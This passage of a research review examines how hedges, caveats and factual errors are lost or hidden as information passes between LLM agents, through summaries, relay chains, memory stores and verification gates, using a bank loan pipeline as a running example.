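| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

After subtracting the 20 abstracts that already had a broad conclusion, the study found that the first three models overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. Asking for accuracy made all three overgeneralize more and, across the models, roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies might make them more likely, just as telling people not to think of something can bring it to mind, but they did not test this. Setting the temperature (the randomness of the model's word choices) to 0 instead of 0.7 lowered the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

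For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also examined summaries that doctors had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest of medical research. These were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times higher in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek than in the doctors' summaries. This is a demanding comparison because the doctors were specialists writing for other specialists, and university press offices might have done worse.

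Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarization because none of its versions produced summaries that differed significantly from the originals. That conclusion is fragile for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which produced 40 broad summaries, one fewer than ChatGPT-4.5. At the usual 0.05 threshold, the difference from the originals was significant for ChatGPT-4.5 (p = 0.047) but not for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (p = 0.064).

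Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that the study measures wording rather than exaggeration of the evidence. The objection is partly right. In one of the study's examples, a summary changes "did not result in significantly more" irregular heartbeats after coffee to "does not significantly increase" them, which would mislead few readers. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were justified. The 26% to 73% is therefore the share of summaries whose wording became broader, and the share that would lead a doctor to a worse decision must be smaller. But the measure also includes serious cases, such as the dulaglutide summary. At the bank, "hotel orders rose in the second quarter" could become "hotel orders are rising", and the analyst might then put the increase into next year's forecast.

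All ten models date from early 2025 or before, but two newer studies find related problems. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had three models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, summarize 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. Unsupported claims were the main failure for all three. Giving the models extra material from a database of medical research improved an automated faithfulness score by 0.013, which was statistically significant but seems too small to matter much in practice.

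*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tested something closer to a pipeline, in which one model wrote notes for a patient's record and another then summarized the record. With the AI-written notes, the summaries were longer, contained more claims that were absent from the reference, and had a lower share of supported claims. The share of claims that contradicted the reference barely changed. In a control experiment, a model reworded existing notes without changing their content, and the effect almost disappeared, so the harm seems to come from what the notes add and not from their style. Neither study counted lost qualifications as Peters and Chin-Yee did, so neither shows whether the newest models overgeneralize less.

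### Why a later stage cannot recover what is missing

Suppose the summary leaves out the fall in revenue. A better analyst might seem like a solution, but a result from information theory limits what any analyst can do. Call the fact in the filing X, the summary Y and the analysis Z. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures how much the summary reduces a reader's uncertainty about the fact. Its unit is the bit, which is the answer to a yes/no question with even odds. The data processing inequality states that if the analyst makes Z only from Y, then

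I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

In words, the analysis cannot contain more information about the filing than the summary did.

The proof is short. A reader who has both documents knows I(X;Y) bits from the summary, plus whatever the analysis adds for someone who already has the summary, written I(X;Z|Y). Counting the analysis first must give the same total:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

Since the analyst used only the summary (Y), the analysis (Z) adds no information about the fact (X) for a reader who has the summary, so the conditional mutual information I(X;Z|Y) is zero. I(X;Y) therefore equals I(X;Z) plus I(X;Y|Z). Because I(X;Y|Z) cannot be negative, I(X;Z) is at most I(X;Y). The two are equal only if the analysis keeps everything the summary had about the fact.

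Suppose revenue fell for half of all applicants. Each stage passes on whether an applicant's revenue fell, but independently flips the answer with probability 0.1. After two stages, the answer is wrong if exactly one of them flipped it, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If e is the probability of a wrong answer, the information left is 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits.

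| Stages | Chance of a wrong answer | Information left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 bit |
| 1 | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 2 | 18% | 0.32 bits |
| 3 | 24.4% | 0.20 bits |

The first stage is right 90% of the time but still loses almost half the information, because the reader does not know which 10% of answers are wrong. This is the earlier correction model with a and r both at 10%. Over successive stages, the error rate climbs toward 50%, which is no better than a coin toss. Some errors are corrected along the way, but only because a second error happens to undo the first.

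An analysis can also become more accurate while containing less information. Suppose instead that 95% of applicants have sound accounts, and that the summary misreports an applicant's status 10% of the time. An analyst who ignored the summary and called every applicant sound would be wrong only 5% of the time, half the summary's error rate, but the analysis would contain no information about this particular furniture maker. A pipeline that fills gaps with whatever is typical could therefore look accurate on average and still be useless for spotting unusual applicants.

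The inequality gives an upper limit on how much information survives, but it doesn't predict how much a real pipeline will lose. It also treats all details alike, whereas a good summary drops the ones that don't matter. It applies only if the later stage has no other source for the fact. The limit doesn't hold for an analyst that reopens the filing, which is one reason to record where each claim came from. It also doesn't hold for an analyst that already has relevant knowledge, though that rarely helps with facts about a single company. Noticing that two figures in the summary conflict doesn't violate the inequality, since the conflict was already in the summary.

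In AI-Q, Hirsch and colleagues replaced the researcher's notes with passages copied from the documents the notes cited, so that the orchestrator could read the source text directly. Over 50 questions, the share of citations that supported their claims rose from 87.6% to 94.1%, and citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Each recall figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the gain in recall is uncertain. Just telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall by the same amount. Neither change had much effect on the reports' quality score.

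### What survives a hundred relays

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested which details disappear first by passing texts through chains of 100 agents. All the agents ran on Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, with no memory of earlier steps. Each received only the previous agent's message and the instruction to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent". They ran 100 chains for each text or condition.

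The first text was an invented 195-word news story about a city, Riverside, that plans to spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 details in it. On average, 8.8 of them (34%) were left at the end. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, after which the number settled at around nine. The text shrank to about 50 words but stayed on topic, so the agents were mostly deleting details rather than replacing them.

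The city's name survived in every chain and the name of the city council in half of them. Sums of money and quantities also survived well. Dates (35%), the 6–3 vote (30%) and people's names survived less often. Percentages, quotations, durations, claims and hedges such as "likely to increase" disappeared first, with half-lives of one to three steps, and just one step for claims and hedges.

For short pipelines, this is the most important result. The bank has four agents, so what happens at step 80 is irrelevant, but the summarizer may drop a detail with a half-life of one step. The filing's "may have fallen" and "unaudited" are the same kind of detail as the hedges lost from the library story.

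Ghafouri and Ferrara then asked one more agent to rewrite the final message for a human reader. The average number of details barely changed, from 8.7 to 8.8. We would expect this from the data processing inequality, because the story was invented and the model had no other source for the missing facts.

The second experiment used ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from very tentative to absurdly confident. They started between 2.4 and 7.2 on an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10. After 100 steps, they all scored around 4.4, with only 0.6 points between the most and least assertive. The tentative texts had gained as much as 1.8 points, and the confident ones had lost as much as 2.6.

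The chain therefore removed most of the connection between how certain the original was and how certain the final text sounded, though it did not make everything more confident. If the bank's pipeline behaved the same way, an audited figure and a rumor could reach the loan officer in the same moderately confident tone.

Disagreement and emotion also faded:

- A text on data privacy began with three points of view. On average, 0.9 of them survived, and the share of texts acknowledging that every option has costs fell from 100% to 59%. The agents tended to turn "some people think" into a framework with principles or pillars.
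- When four arguments about a policy appeared in one text, the more persuasive ones kept 25% of their content and the weaker ones 14%. There was no consistent advantage for either side of the debate.
- Strongly emotional posts about changing jobs became much calmer. Anxious posts were still recognizably anxious in 96% of chains after 100 steps, but in only 27% after the last agent rewrote them for a human reader. Most of these rewrites sounded hopeful.

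One request to address a human changed the tone of the anxious posts more than a hundred relays had, so the bank's writer could turn a worried analysis into an encouraging recommendation at the last stage.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also recruited about 200 people for each type of text and showed them either the original or the version from the end of a chain. Readers of the original library story answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the relayed version. Most readers of the relayed version still knew how much the city would spend (78%) and how many residents approved (88%), but almost none knew the number of new jobs (2%) or which councilman had voted against the plan (1%). These readers noticed that something was missing, rating the story 2.9 out of 7 for having enough information, compared with 3.5 for the original.

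Relaying the sweetener texts raised readers' trust in them. Readers rated the tentative text's credibility 3.8 out of 7 in its original form and 4.4 after the chain. They also found the relayed version's level of confidence more appropriate (4.7 against 3.7). The confident text improved in similar ways. However, readers of the relayed texts were no more willing to use sweeteners.

These results come from different texts, so they don't show that people trust a text more as it loses information. The originals about sweeteners were also very odd. One calls sweeteners "vague alternatives to sugar", and another describes doubting them as "pure delusion". Readers may have preferred the relayed versions because they were written in normal prose. A fairer test would start from an ordinary, well-written article with the right amount of caution and check whether readers still preferred the relayed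 version.

The experiments also used only one model and one generic instruction, which encourages each agent to shorten the text but doesn't specify what the final reader needs. The bank's agents have different jobs, and the summarizer's prompt would specify that the page is for a credit decision. Few real pipelines have close to 100 stages. The exact survival rates are therefore a poor guide to what would survive in the bank's pipeline, although the fast early loss of hedges and attributions is harder to dismiss.

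People playing the same game lose information too. In *Remembering* (1932), the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had one person read a story and write it down from memory, gave that version to the next person, and so on. He called this serial reproduction. The stories became shorter and more conventional, and names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings. Gemini kept the city and the sum of money much better than people kept such details. Ghafouri and Ferrara also point out that human chains usually change a message in one direction, whereas they found convergence from both sides, and that emotional material tends to survive retelling among people.

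Part of the explanation may be that Bartlett's participants had to remember the story, while each agent had the previous message in its input. When the bank's summarizer drops "unaudited", the word is still in its input, and instructions can influence which words it selects. Asking it to state the audit status of every figure might therefore work better than a general request for accuracy. But the general request backfired badly for Peters and Chin-Yee, so the bank should test the specific instruction before relying on it.

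## How tentative findings turn into confident statements

Organizations had this problem long before AI agents existed. A bank's credit director can't read every applicant's filings, so junior staff read them and send up their conclusions. *Organizations* (March and Simon, 1993; first published in 1958) calls this uncertainty absorption, which happens when someone draws an inference from evidence and passes on only the inference.

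The person closest to the evidence usually absorbs the uncertainty. This gives a junior analyst real influence over the decision, through choosing how much doubt to leave in. Organizations need uncertainty to be absorbed because managers can take in only limited information. It also lets departments plan around the same figure. A factory and its purchasing office can both work from one sales forecast without each weighing the market research again.

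The drawback is that the recipient can hardly judge the conclusion. The credit director can check whether a report is consistent with itself and with other reports, but mostly has to trust or distrust whoever wrote it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* describes the same difficulty with expert advice, where decision-makers have to guess how strong the evidence is if experts don't tell them.

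A human director may know that one analyst is always gloomy about retailers, and can phone the analyst to ask how reliable a figure is. The bank's writer agent usually has only the text it received and no record of how often the analyst agent has been wrong.

### A near-tie that looks like a firm finding

Shi and colleagues call it "confidence laundering" when an agent passes a shaky decision to the next agent in a form that makes it look reliable. A complete database query looks ready to run, and a filled-in field looks validated, however uncertain the agent that produced them was.

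Suppose the bank's analyst reports repayment risk to the writer in a single field, which must contain "low", "medium" or "high". The analyst puts the probabilities of these at 3%, 95% and 2% for a bakery and at 34%, 36% and 30% for the furniture maker, but enters "medium" for both.

Entropy measures how much uncertainty the field leaves out. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over the options, which comes to 0.33 bits for the bakery and 1.58 bits for the furniture maker, almost the maximum for three options. The writer receives only one option for each company, so the entropy after the handoff is zero. A writer that was told about the furniture maker's near-tie could ask for audited accounts, but one that receives only the field has to treat the two companies alike.

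March and Simon's junior analyst could at least add a sentence of doubt to the report. This field has no room for one.

### Memories that outlive the facts

Agents that deal with the same customer over several months often store notes between sessions. Memory products such as mem0 and LangMem have a language model extract short, standalone facts from each conversation, and later agents retrieve the facts without the conversation. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested what happens to outdated and tentative claims when they are extracted and retrieved this way.

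In the main test, an agent controls access to a company's resources. Each user has one of four clearance levels (viewer, editor, admin or owner), and the agent can grant a request, deny it, or escalate it. Early in a conversation, someone mentions that Alice has become an admin, which is true at the time. The conversation then moves on to other topics. Alice later becomes a viewer again, but this change never reaches the memory.

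Both mem0 and LangMem stored the promotion as a fact. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrongly granted 69% of Alice's requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the correction came up in the same conversation, both products updated their records and the agent wrongly granted none of her requests.

The bank could easily have the same problem without anyone lying or attacking the system. Suppose the furniture maker's owner tells the bank's assistant about the new hotel contract in March. In June the hotel chain cancels, and the owner mentions it only in a phone call to the branch. In September, the retriever finds a stored note that the company has a three-year contract with a hotel chain.

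The records did contain some information about time. LangMem kept the original "last week", which becomes more misleading as the record ages, while mem0 replaced the phrase with "around June 19, 2026". Neither record showed whether anyone had checked Alice's role since.

The percentages mean fairly little. Each covers 16 requests, so the two products differed by one request. The agent mostly followed whatever clearance was in memory, so the rates depend heavily on how many of the 16 requests an admin was allowed to make. Kwon built all the scenarios by hand and does not estimate how often this happens in real products.

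Kwon also describes the original remarks as hedged, but one of the test sentences, "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday", is casual and expresses no doubt. Tests of Zep, a third memory product, give better evidence about real hedges. Across 12 names, Zep recorded a promotion introduced with "rumor has it" as fact 11 times and dropped the attribution from a claim all 12 times. It never turned "probably an admin" into a plain fact. Rewriting therefore removes some kinds of doubt much more than others.

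### How agents respond to wording

Kwon then skipped the memory products and put the false claim about Alice directly into the prompts of five models, changing only its wording. The table shows the share of requests each model wrongly granted.

| Wording of the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
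| "A user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| From the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Kwon concludes that the agents respond to how confidently a claim is worded and not to its source. The part about wording is well supported within this task. The models weren't simply inclined to approve requests, since a false claim that lowered Alice's clearance had a similar effect, making three models deny requests they should have granted.

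The second half needs a qualification because the repeated 81% is the highest rate the mix of requests allowed. The plain statement already reached it, so naming an official source could not increase the number of wrong grants. The test can only show whether a weak source lowers that number, and attributing the statement to an unnamed user made a large difference only for Haiku. That is still a concern for the bank, where "the owner says orders are up" and "the audited accounts show orders are up" should lead to different estimates.

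The hedges "probably", "may" and "might" reduced wrong grants the most. "Reportedly" had no effect on four of the five models, and Llama still granted 68% of requests. When Sonnet granted access anyway, its explanation mentioned the doubtful evidence in 18 of 19 cases, while the explanations from GPT-4o mini and Llama never did. An agent can therefore receive a caveat intact, and even mention it in its explanation, without changing its decision.

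Stronger models may handle this better. GPT-5.4, the most capable model in the study, wrongly granted 5% of requests when the claim was hearsay ("rumor has it", "someone said" or "reportedly"). The smaller GPT-5.4 mini wrongly granted 41%, so a bank that uses cheaper models for routine stages should test those models too.

### Labels, instructions and a second source

Marking doubtful memories as unverified helps some models more than others. Without a label, all five models wrongly granted 77% of requests in one version of the access task. With the label, Sonnet's rate fell to 18%, Haiku's to 33% and Llama's to 71%, while GPT-4o mini's and Qwen's didn't change. The label also led to unnecessary escalations when the memory was correct. Sonnet escalated 42% of requests that it could have decided, and Haiku 74%.

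A stronger instruction not to trust the memory stopped the models from wrongly granting requests, but they also escalated every request when the memory was right. This is unsurprising, because the instruction told them to escalate any decision that depended on the memory, and they had no other information to use. At the bank, a similar instruction about unaudited figures would send every small company's application to the loan officer.

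Kwon suggests that the label fails because it sits beside a confidently worded sentence, whereas "probably" makes the claim itself tentative. This is plausible, but the results don't fully support it. In one experiment with a budget-approval task, GPT-4o mini's rate of wrong approvals was 66% with or without a note that the figure was "never reconciled". In another experiment, a very similar note reduced the rate from 38% to zero. The effect of a caveat seems to depend on unexpected details of the prompt, so the bank would have to test its own wording.

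Changing what goes into the memory worked better. Kwon told the extracting model to keep any hedge or attribution and never turn a tentative claim into a settled fact. For claims based on hearsay, wrong grants fell from 45% to 10%, and escalations rose from 35% to 70%. Most of the improvement therefore came from escalating doubtful cases, which is a reasonable response to a rumor but creates more work for people. Claims that were originally stated confidently were still recorded that way, and the agent still acted on them.

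Giving the agent a second source was the most effective change. When it could also look Alice up in a staff directory, all three models tested made the right decision every time without escalating, even when the memory stated the false claim plainly. The directory was always right by design, though, so the test didn't cover what happens when the second source is also out of date.

### Why strong claims weaken while hedges disappear

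Ghafouri and Ferrara's relay chains seem to conflict with the idea that agents make claims sound more certain. Over a hundred handoffs, tentative texts became more assertive, but confident texts became less so.

Rewriting probably removes emphasis as well as doubt. "Revenue may have fallen about 8%" and "revenue has unquestionably collapsed by 8%" can both become "revenue fell 8%". That plain sentence is somewhere in the middle of a scale that rates the tone of a whole text, so both rewrites are moves toward the center.

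Dropping "may have" affects a decision much more than dropping "unquestionably", because it turns a possibility into a finding. A lender would probably act on the plain sentence even without "unquestionably". In Kwon's tests, agents acted on plain statements as readily as on statements that cited official records, so a moderately worded claim can still lead to a very firm decision. This explanation combines two separate experiments, so it would be worth testing directly by following one hedged claim through a relay and measuring what the last agent does with it.

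People show a related pattern. Graeber and coauthors had participants pass on economic forecasts by word of mouth, and found that reliable and unreliable messages had similar influence on listeners after retelling. Listeners' beliefs also moved less on average, so reliable messages lost some of their influence. The people passing on the messages left out reliability because it slipped their minds, not because they thought it unimportant, and targeted reminders fixed the problem. Kwon's instruction to keep hedges is a rough equivalent for agents.

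### Ways to pass doubt on

If the bank wants the doubt in the filing to reach the loan officer, it has several ways to send it.

| Form | Example | What it preserves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "Confidence: 0.6" | The amount of doubt | Gives no reason for the doubt |
| Verbal caveat | "Revenue may have fallen about 8%, unaudited" | The reason, and roughly how much doubt | Takes up space, and later stages may cut it |
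| Listed alternatives | "Fell (60%), steady (30%), rose (10%)" | The options that lost | Can leave out the right answer |
| Internal representation | A list of numbers from inside the model | More detail about the model's state | People can't read it, and the receiver needs special training |

Shi and colleagues compared how well several of these preserve doubt. They had a small model, Qwen-1.5B, answer each question 20 times by searching the web. They counted the model as fairly certain if its answers mostly agreed and as uncertain if they were scattered. They then tested whether a separate predictor could tell the uncertain cases from the others.

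The measure was AUROC, the chance that the predictor ranks a random uncertain case above a random certain one, where random guessing would score 0.5. The predictor scored 0.62 from the answer alone, 0.67 with a numerical score added, 0.79 with a written description of the doubt, and 0.87 with numbers from the model's hidden state, the internal values it computes while producing text.

The accuracy figures are less impressive than these scores suggest. By the study's strictest definition, about 79% of the questions were uncertain. If the predictor was tested on the same mix, calling every case uncertain would have been about 79% accurate. Predictions from the numerical score were 77% accurate, those from the written description 79%, and those from the hidden state 89%, so only the hidden state would have clearly done better. The test also shows only that the doubt can be recovered from the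 message, not that an agent would act on it.

#### Numbers

A number adds almost nothing to the length of a message, and ordinary software can act on it, for example by sending every application below 0.7 to a person. But its meaning can change on the way. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, point out that a signal may change its scope, form, user or purpose when it moves between components. If the bank's retriever gives a passage 0.9 for closely matching the search terms, the analyst could read this as a 90% chance that revenue fell. A score accurate enough to sort applications by risk may also be too inaccurate to approve loans automatically.

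Sometimes an agent needs only numbers. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) describes a case in which three agents judge whether a machine is faulty. Each sees its own sensor reading, which is right 70% of the time, and all three see the same inspection result. Their probabilities are enough for a good joint estimate if someone combines them properly.

This is easy to get wrong. Suppose half of the machines are faulty, and an inspection that is right 80% of the time indicates a fault. One agent's sensor agrees with the inspection, and the other two agents' sensors disagree. The first agent should report a 90% chance of a fault, and the other two should each report 63%.

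- Averaging the three reports gives 72%.
- Multiplying their odds gives 96%, because the shared inspection counts three times.
- Counting the inspection only once gives the right answer, 63%.

The same mistake is possible at the bank. If the summarizer and the analyst each report 80% confidence based on the same filing, a writer that treats these as independent opinions would arrive at 94% (odds of 4 × 4 to 1, starting from even odds), even though the filing is no more reliable than before.

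Probabilities don't help when facts matter only in combination. In another task from the same paper, one agent has a customer's requirements and another has a product's specifications, and neither alone can tell whether the product fits. At the bank, one agent might have an old loan contract that forbids new borrowing if revenue falls by more than 5%, while another has the filing that shows revenue fell by 8%. Neither could give a useful probability that the new loan would break the contract, so they have to report the 5% limit and the 8% fall.

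#### Words

A verbal caveat can give the reason for the doubt, which a score such as "Confidence: 0.6" leaves out. The reason matters because different reasons call for different responses. If the figure is unaudited, the bank can ask for audited accounts. If the retriever found two conflicting filings, the bank should find out which one is current.

Kwon's results show that whether the next agent uses the caveat depends on the model and the wording. The safest wording probably states both the doubt and its consequence, such as "Revenue may have fallen about 8%. The figure is unaudited, so the repayment estimate should also cover a larger fall." This gives the analyst a specific calculation to do instead of an instruction to distrust the page. Sun and colleagues' experiment offers some support, since notes that explicitly stated a block never led to a forbidden action. Still, this particular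 wording is a suggestion and would need testing.

#### Alternatives and internal representations

The group that described confidence laundering also tested a system that passes on several possible answers along with part of the model's hidden state (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *LProp*).

The first agent reads some evidence and keeps a list of candidate answers. Each candidate has a probability and 64 numbers condensed from the hidden state. The receiving agent doesn't get the original evidence, but it does get new evidence, which it uses to revise each candidate's probability:

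new probability ∝ [(1 − α) × inherited probability + α × probability from new evidence] × exp(ρ)

Here α controls how much the receiver relies on the new evidence alone, and ρ raises or lowers a candidate based on its stored numbers and what the new evidence shows. The system then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. For some tasks α is zero, and ρ makes the whole adjustment. A small trained network makes these adjustments while the language model stays unchanged.

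In one recorded example, the first agent assigned 92% probability to a wrong answer to a statistics question and 5% to the right one. The probability of the right answer rose to 77% after the receiving agent got a new derivation, and to 87% after the derivation was checked. The example shows how an answer the first agent considered unlikely can recover if the handoff includes it, though the researchers picked it afterward to illustrate a success.

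LProp gave better answers than the best of four rival methods in all eight comparisons, which covered four sets of questions and two models. The gains ranged from 0.3 to 12.1 percentage points, measured by word overlap for HotpotQA and by the share of right answers for the other sets. LProp also used the fewest tokens every time, on average 61% fewer than AUQ, a method that stores written confidence notes and has the model reflect on them. The token counts exclude training.

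The comparison is somewhat uneven because LProp was trained on 512 to 4,096 questions per setting, while competing methods were trained only where they required it. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the best competing method answered 78.7% correctly with Qwen3-8B. A trained receiver almost the same size as LProp's, but without the inherited hidden-state numbers, reached 81.9%, and the full system reached 84.0%. A good part of LProp's lead may therefore come from training.

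A more useful comparison used the same questions and new evidence throughout and changed only what the first agent passed on. In one version it passed on only the candidates' probabilities, and in another a text summary of the original evidence, up to 128 tokens long. The table shows how many of the first agent's wrong answers each receiver corrected, which is r in the earlier correction model.

| Handoff | BoolQ | StrategyQA | MMLU mathematics | HotpotQA |
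|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities only | 49% | 20% | 24% | 0.4% |
| Short text summary | 58% | 38% | 36% | 4% |
| LProp | 63% | 44% | 39% | 8% |

LProp also turned between 1% and 8% of right answers into wrong ones. Passing on only the candidate answers and their probabilities made little difference. The number of right final answers rose by one out of 314 in multiple-choice mathematics and fell by three out of 512 on HotpotQA. The receiver was a small trained network, so a language model might make better use of a written list. On HotpotQA, no version of LProp could recover an answer that was missing from the first agent's list of at most four candidates.

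The text summary's final accuracy was only 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points below LProp's. That gap is smaller than the margins of error the researchers report for LProp's answers in their main experiment, which are 2.3 to 4.0 points. LProp probably has some advantage, since it came first on all four sets. But the summary has large practical benefits, because it works with any language model and a loan officer can read it.

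LProp, by contrast, needs access to the model's hidden states, which companies that sell their models only as an online service usually don't provide. Its numbers are also specific to one model, so the bank might have to retrain the system whenever it replaced the model.

All these receivers also got new evidence after the handoff. The bank's analyst and writer get none, so knowing more about the doubt would mostly help them decide when to ask for more documents or send the application to the loan officer.

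## Why errors get harder to detect as they change form

A loan officer who doubts a recommendation still has to find the mistake behind it, and how hard that is depends on the form the mistake has taken by then. Suppose the summarizer copies the furniture maker's material costs as $4.6 million when the filing lists $4.0 million. Anyone with the filing can find this error in a minute by looking up the figure.

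The analyst compares $4.6 million with the previous year's $3.9 million and reports that material costs rose 18%, when they actually rose 3%. The filing doesn't state a growth rate, so a checker now has to work out which two figures the analyst used, find them and redo the division.

The writer then says that the company is "under cost pressure". A rise of 10% or 30% could have led to the same words, so nobody can recover the 18% from them, let alone the $4.6 million. The sentence isn't clearly false either, because a company whose costs rose 3% may also be under some pressure. *VeriFin* (2026), which presents a system for checking financial claims, similarly warns that a plausible explanation can hide a wrong input, reporting period, unit or calculation.

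### Wrong figures in a financial pipeline

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Singh and Pawar (2026) measured how error detection changes along a pipeline of four agents. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency. Only the researcher has access to the filings.

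The experiment used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions about real filings, with answers written by experts. After the researcher had finished, a program altered two or three numbers per question, 346 in all. It shifted dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

Two checkers then examined every agent's output. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without access to any source, and a simple program compared the numbers with the expert answers, the supporting passages and the researcher's unaltered output.

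| Output of | GPT-4o judge | Number matcher | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

For both checkers, detection fell most when the analyst turned the figures into calculations. The reviewer made little difference, which makes sense because it mostly edited the writer's text.

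Singh and Pawar call the loss of detectability nearly irreversible, which describes many of the errors but not most of them. Of all the errors, 70.5% were found by at least one checker at every stage. In 30 cases, both checkers missed an error at one stage, but a checker found it at a later stage.

The table's percentages are shares of all 346 errors, including any that the agents had dropped, so they don't separate errors that became hard to see from errors that were no longer in the text. In a separate run without checks, on a different model, the wrong figure appeared in 92.2% of cases after the analyst, 65.9% after the writer and 60.7% after the reviewer. Part of the decline in detection therefore probably reflects missing figures. A missing figure can still leave harm behind, because a conclusion based on it, such as "under cost pressure", can stay in the report after the $4.6 million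 is removed.

A stronger judge catches more errors but still misses some. Singh and Pawar gave the researcher's altered output to four other models, again without sources. Detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. Altered percentages were the easiest to catch because many looked implausible, and three of the four models found at least 96% of them. The same three models found only 70% to 86% of altered dollar amounts, because a cost figure that is 15% too high can still look plausible for a large company.

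The paper projects that even Qwen's detection would fall to 60–65% by the last stage, but it doesn't test this. Newer models may well do better. Still, if $4.0 million and $4.6 million both fit everything else on the page, no model can tell from the page alone which is right.

### Gates at the handoffs

In their main experiment, Singh and Pawar compared three versions of the pipeline, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first had no checks. The second had an end check, which ran the number-matching program only on the finished report. The third used the same program as a gate at each of the three handoffs, where it marked wrong numbers and added an instruction for the next agent to use the corrected figures.

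| | No check | End check | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of inserted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates used no language model and added about 0.9 seconds in total. They flagged 266 errors and rejected a correct value only once. But in 87 of the 266 cases, the next agent removed the wrong number without replacing it with the right one.

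Singh and Pawar blame these gaps for the lower quality score. The score measured only internal consistency, so a fluent report built on a false figure could score higher than an accurate report with missing information. The drop in quality may also be smaller than the 0.51 points they report. Reports with the end check scored 0.28 points higher than those with no check, but the end check could not change a report, so that difference must be variation between runs. The gated reports scored 0.23 points below those with no check, a difference small enough to be variation too.

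#### What each gate caught

The first gate flagged 75.4% of the errors, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%. From these figures, Singh and Pawar build a model in which an error passes through four states: raw fact, derived figure, narrative and invisible. Its chance of getting past a gate is one minus that gate's detection rate, and its chance of surviving the pipeline is the product:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

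The measured survival rate was 16.2%. The paper attributes the difference to numbers the agents had reformatted, and recommends spending on the first gate before the others.

However, the model's detection rates overstate how much harder the errors became to catch. Each rate is a share of all 346 errors, but only 70.2% of them were still present at the second gate and 24.6% at the third. If the gates flagged only errors that were still present, the first caught 78% of those available, the second 74% and the third 43%. The rate still drops at the third gate, but by far less than the unadjusted fall from 75.4% to 10.7%. The errors that reached the third gate had also survived two identical gates, so they may have been unusually difficult to catch from the start.

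Multiplying the rates also assumes that the gates fail independently. If they did, together they would have caught 89.4% of the errors, but they caught 76.9%. The first gate missed 85 errors, and the other two found only five of those. A program that can't match "$71.2 billion" with "71200" in a table with figures in millions will probably fail every time, so running it again adds little. A different kind of check might find more, provided it didn't tend to miss the same errors.

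The later gates may have helped in another way. The first gate flagged 75.4% of the errors, but the wrong figure was still present after the analyst in 70.2% of cases, compared with 92.2% without gates. That 22-point difference grew to 41 points after the writer. Perhaps the agents needed a second reminder, or some analysts merely quoted the wrong figure next to its correction. Singh and Pawar didn't test the first gate alone, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement it would have achieved.

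### Does timing matter more than method?

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether a pipeline verifies at all. Their experiment can't support this, mainly because the early gates could correct errors and the end check could not. Even if the end check had found every error, all of them would have stayed in the report. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of checking early from the effect of correcting errors.

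A fairer test would let the end check send the report back with the right figures. That check might do quite well, since the number matcher in the first experiment still found 67.1% of the errors in the reviewer's output. Financial prose often keeps the numbers, as in "costs rose 18% to $4.6 million", so the errors had only partly changed form.

The gates also had reference values, which the bank lacks. It could compare the summarizer's page with the filing, but real mistakes may be harder to catch this way than altered numbers. If the summarizer took last year's costs from the neighboring column, a program that only searched the filing for the number would find it and pass the error. Singh and Pawar also acknowledge that they didn't test errors smaller than 5%.

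Finally, every error was inserted right after the first stage. This favors the first gate, which can't catch mistakes that later agents make.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) studied where errors arise naturally by generating summaries of 22 books in several steps and answers to questions about 1,479 news articles. Their tool, VeriTrail, takes a claim from the final text, looks for support in the texts that the last step used, and works back toward the source. If a claim has support in one intermediate text but not in the material that text was based on, the error probably entered when that text was generated.

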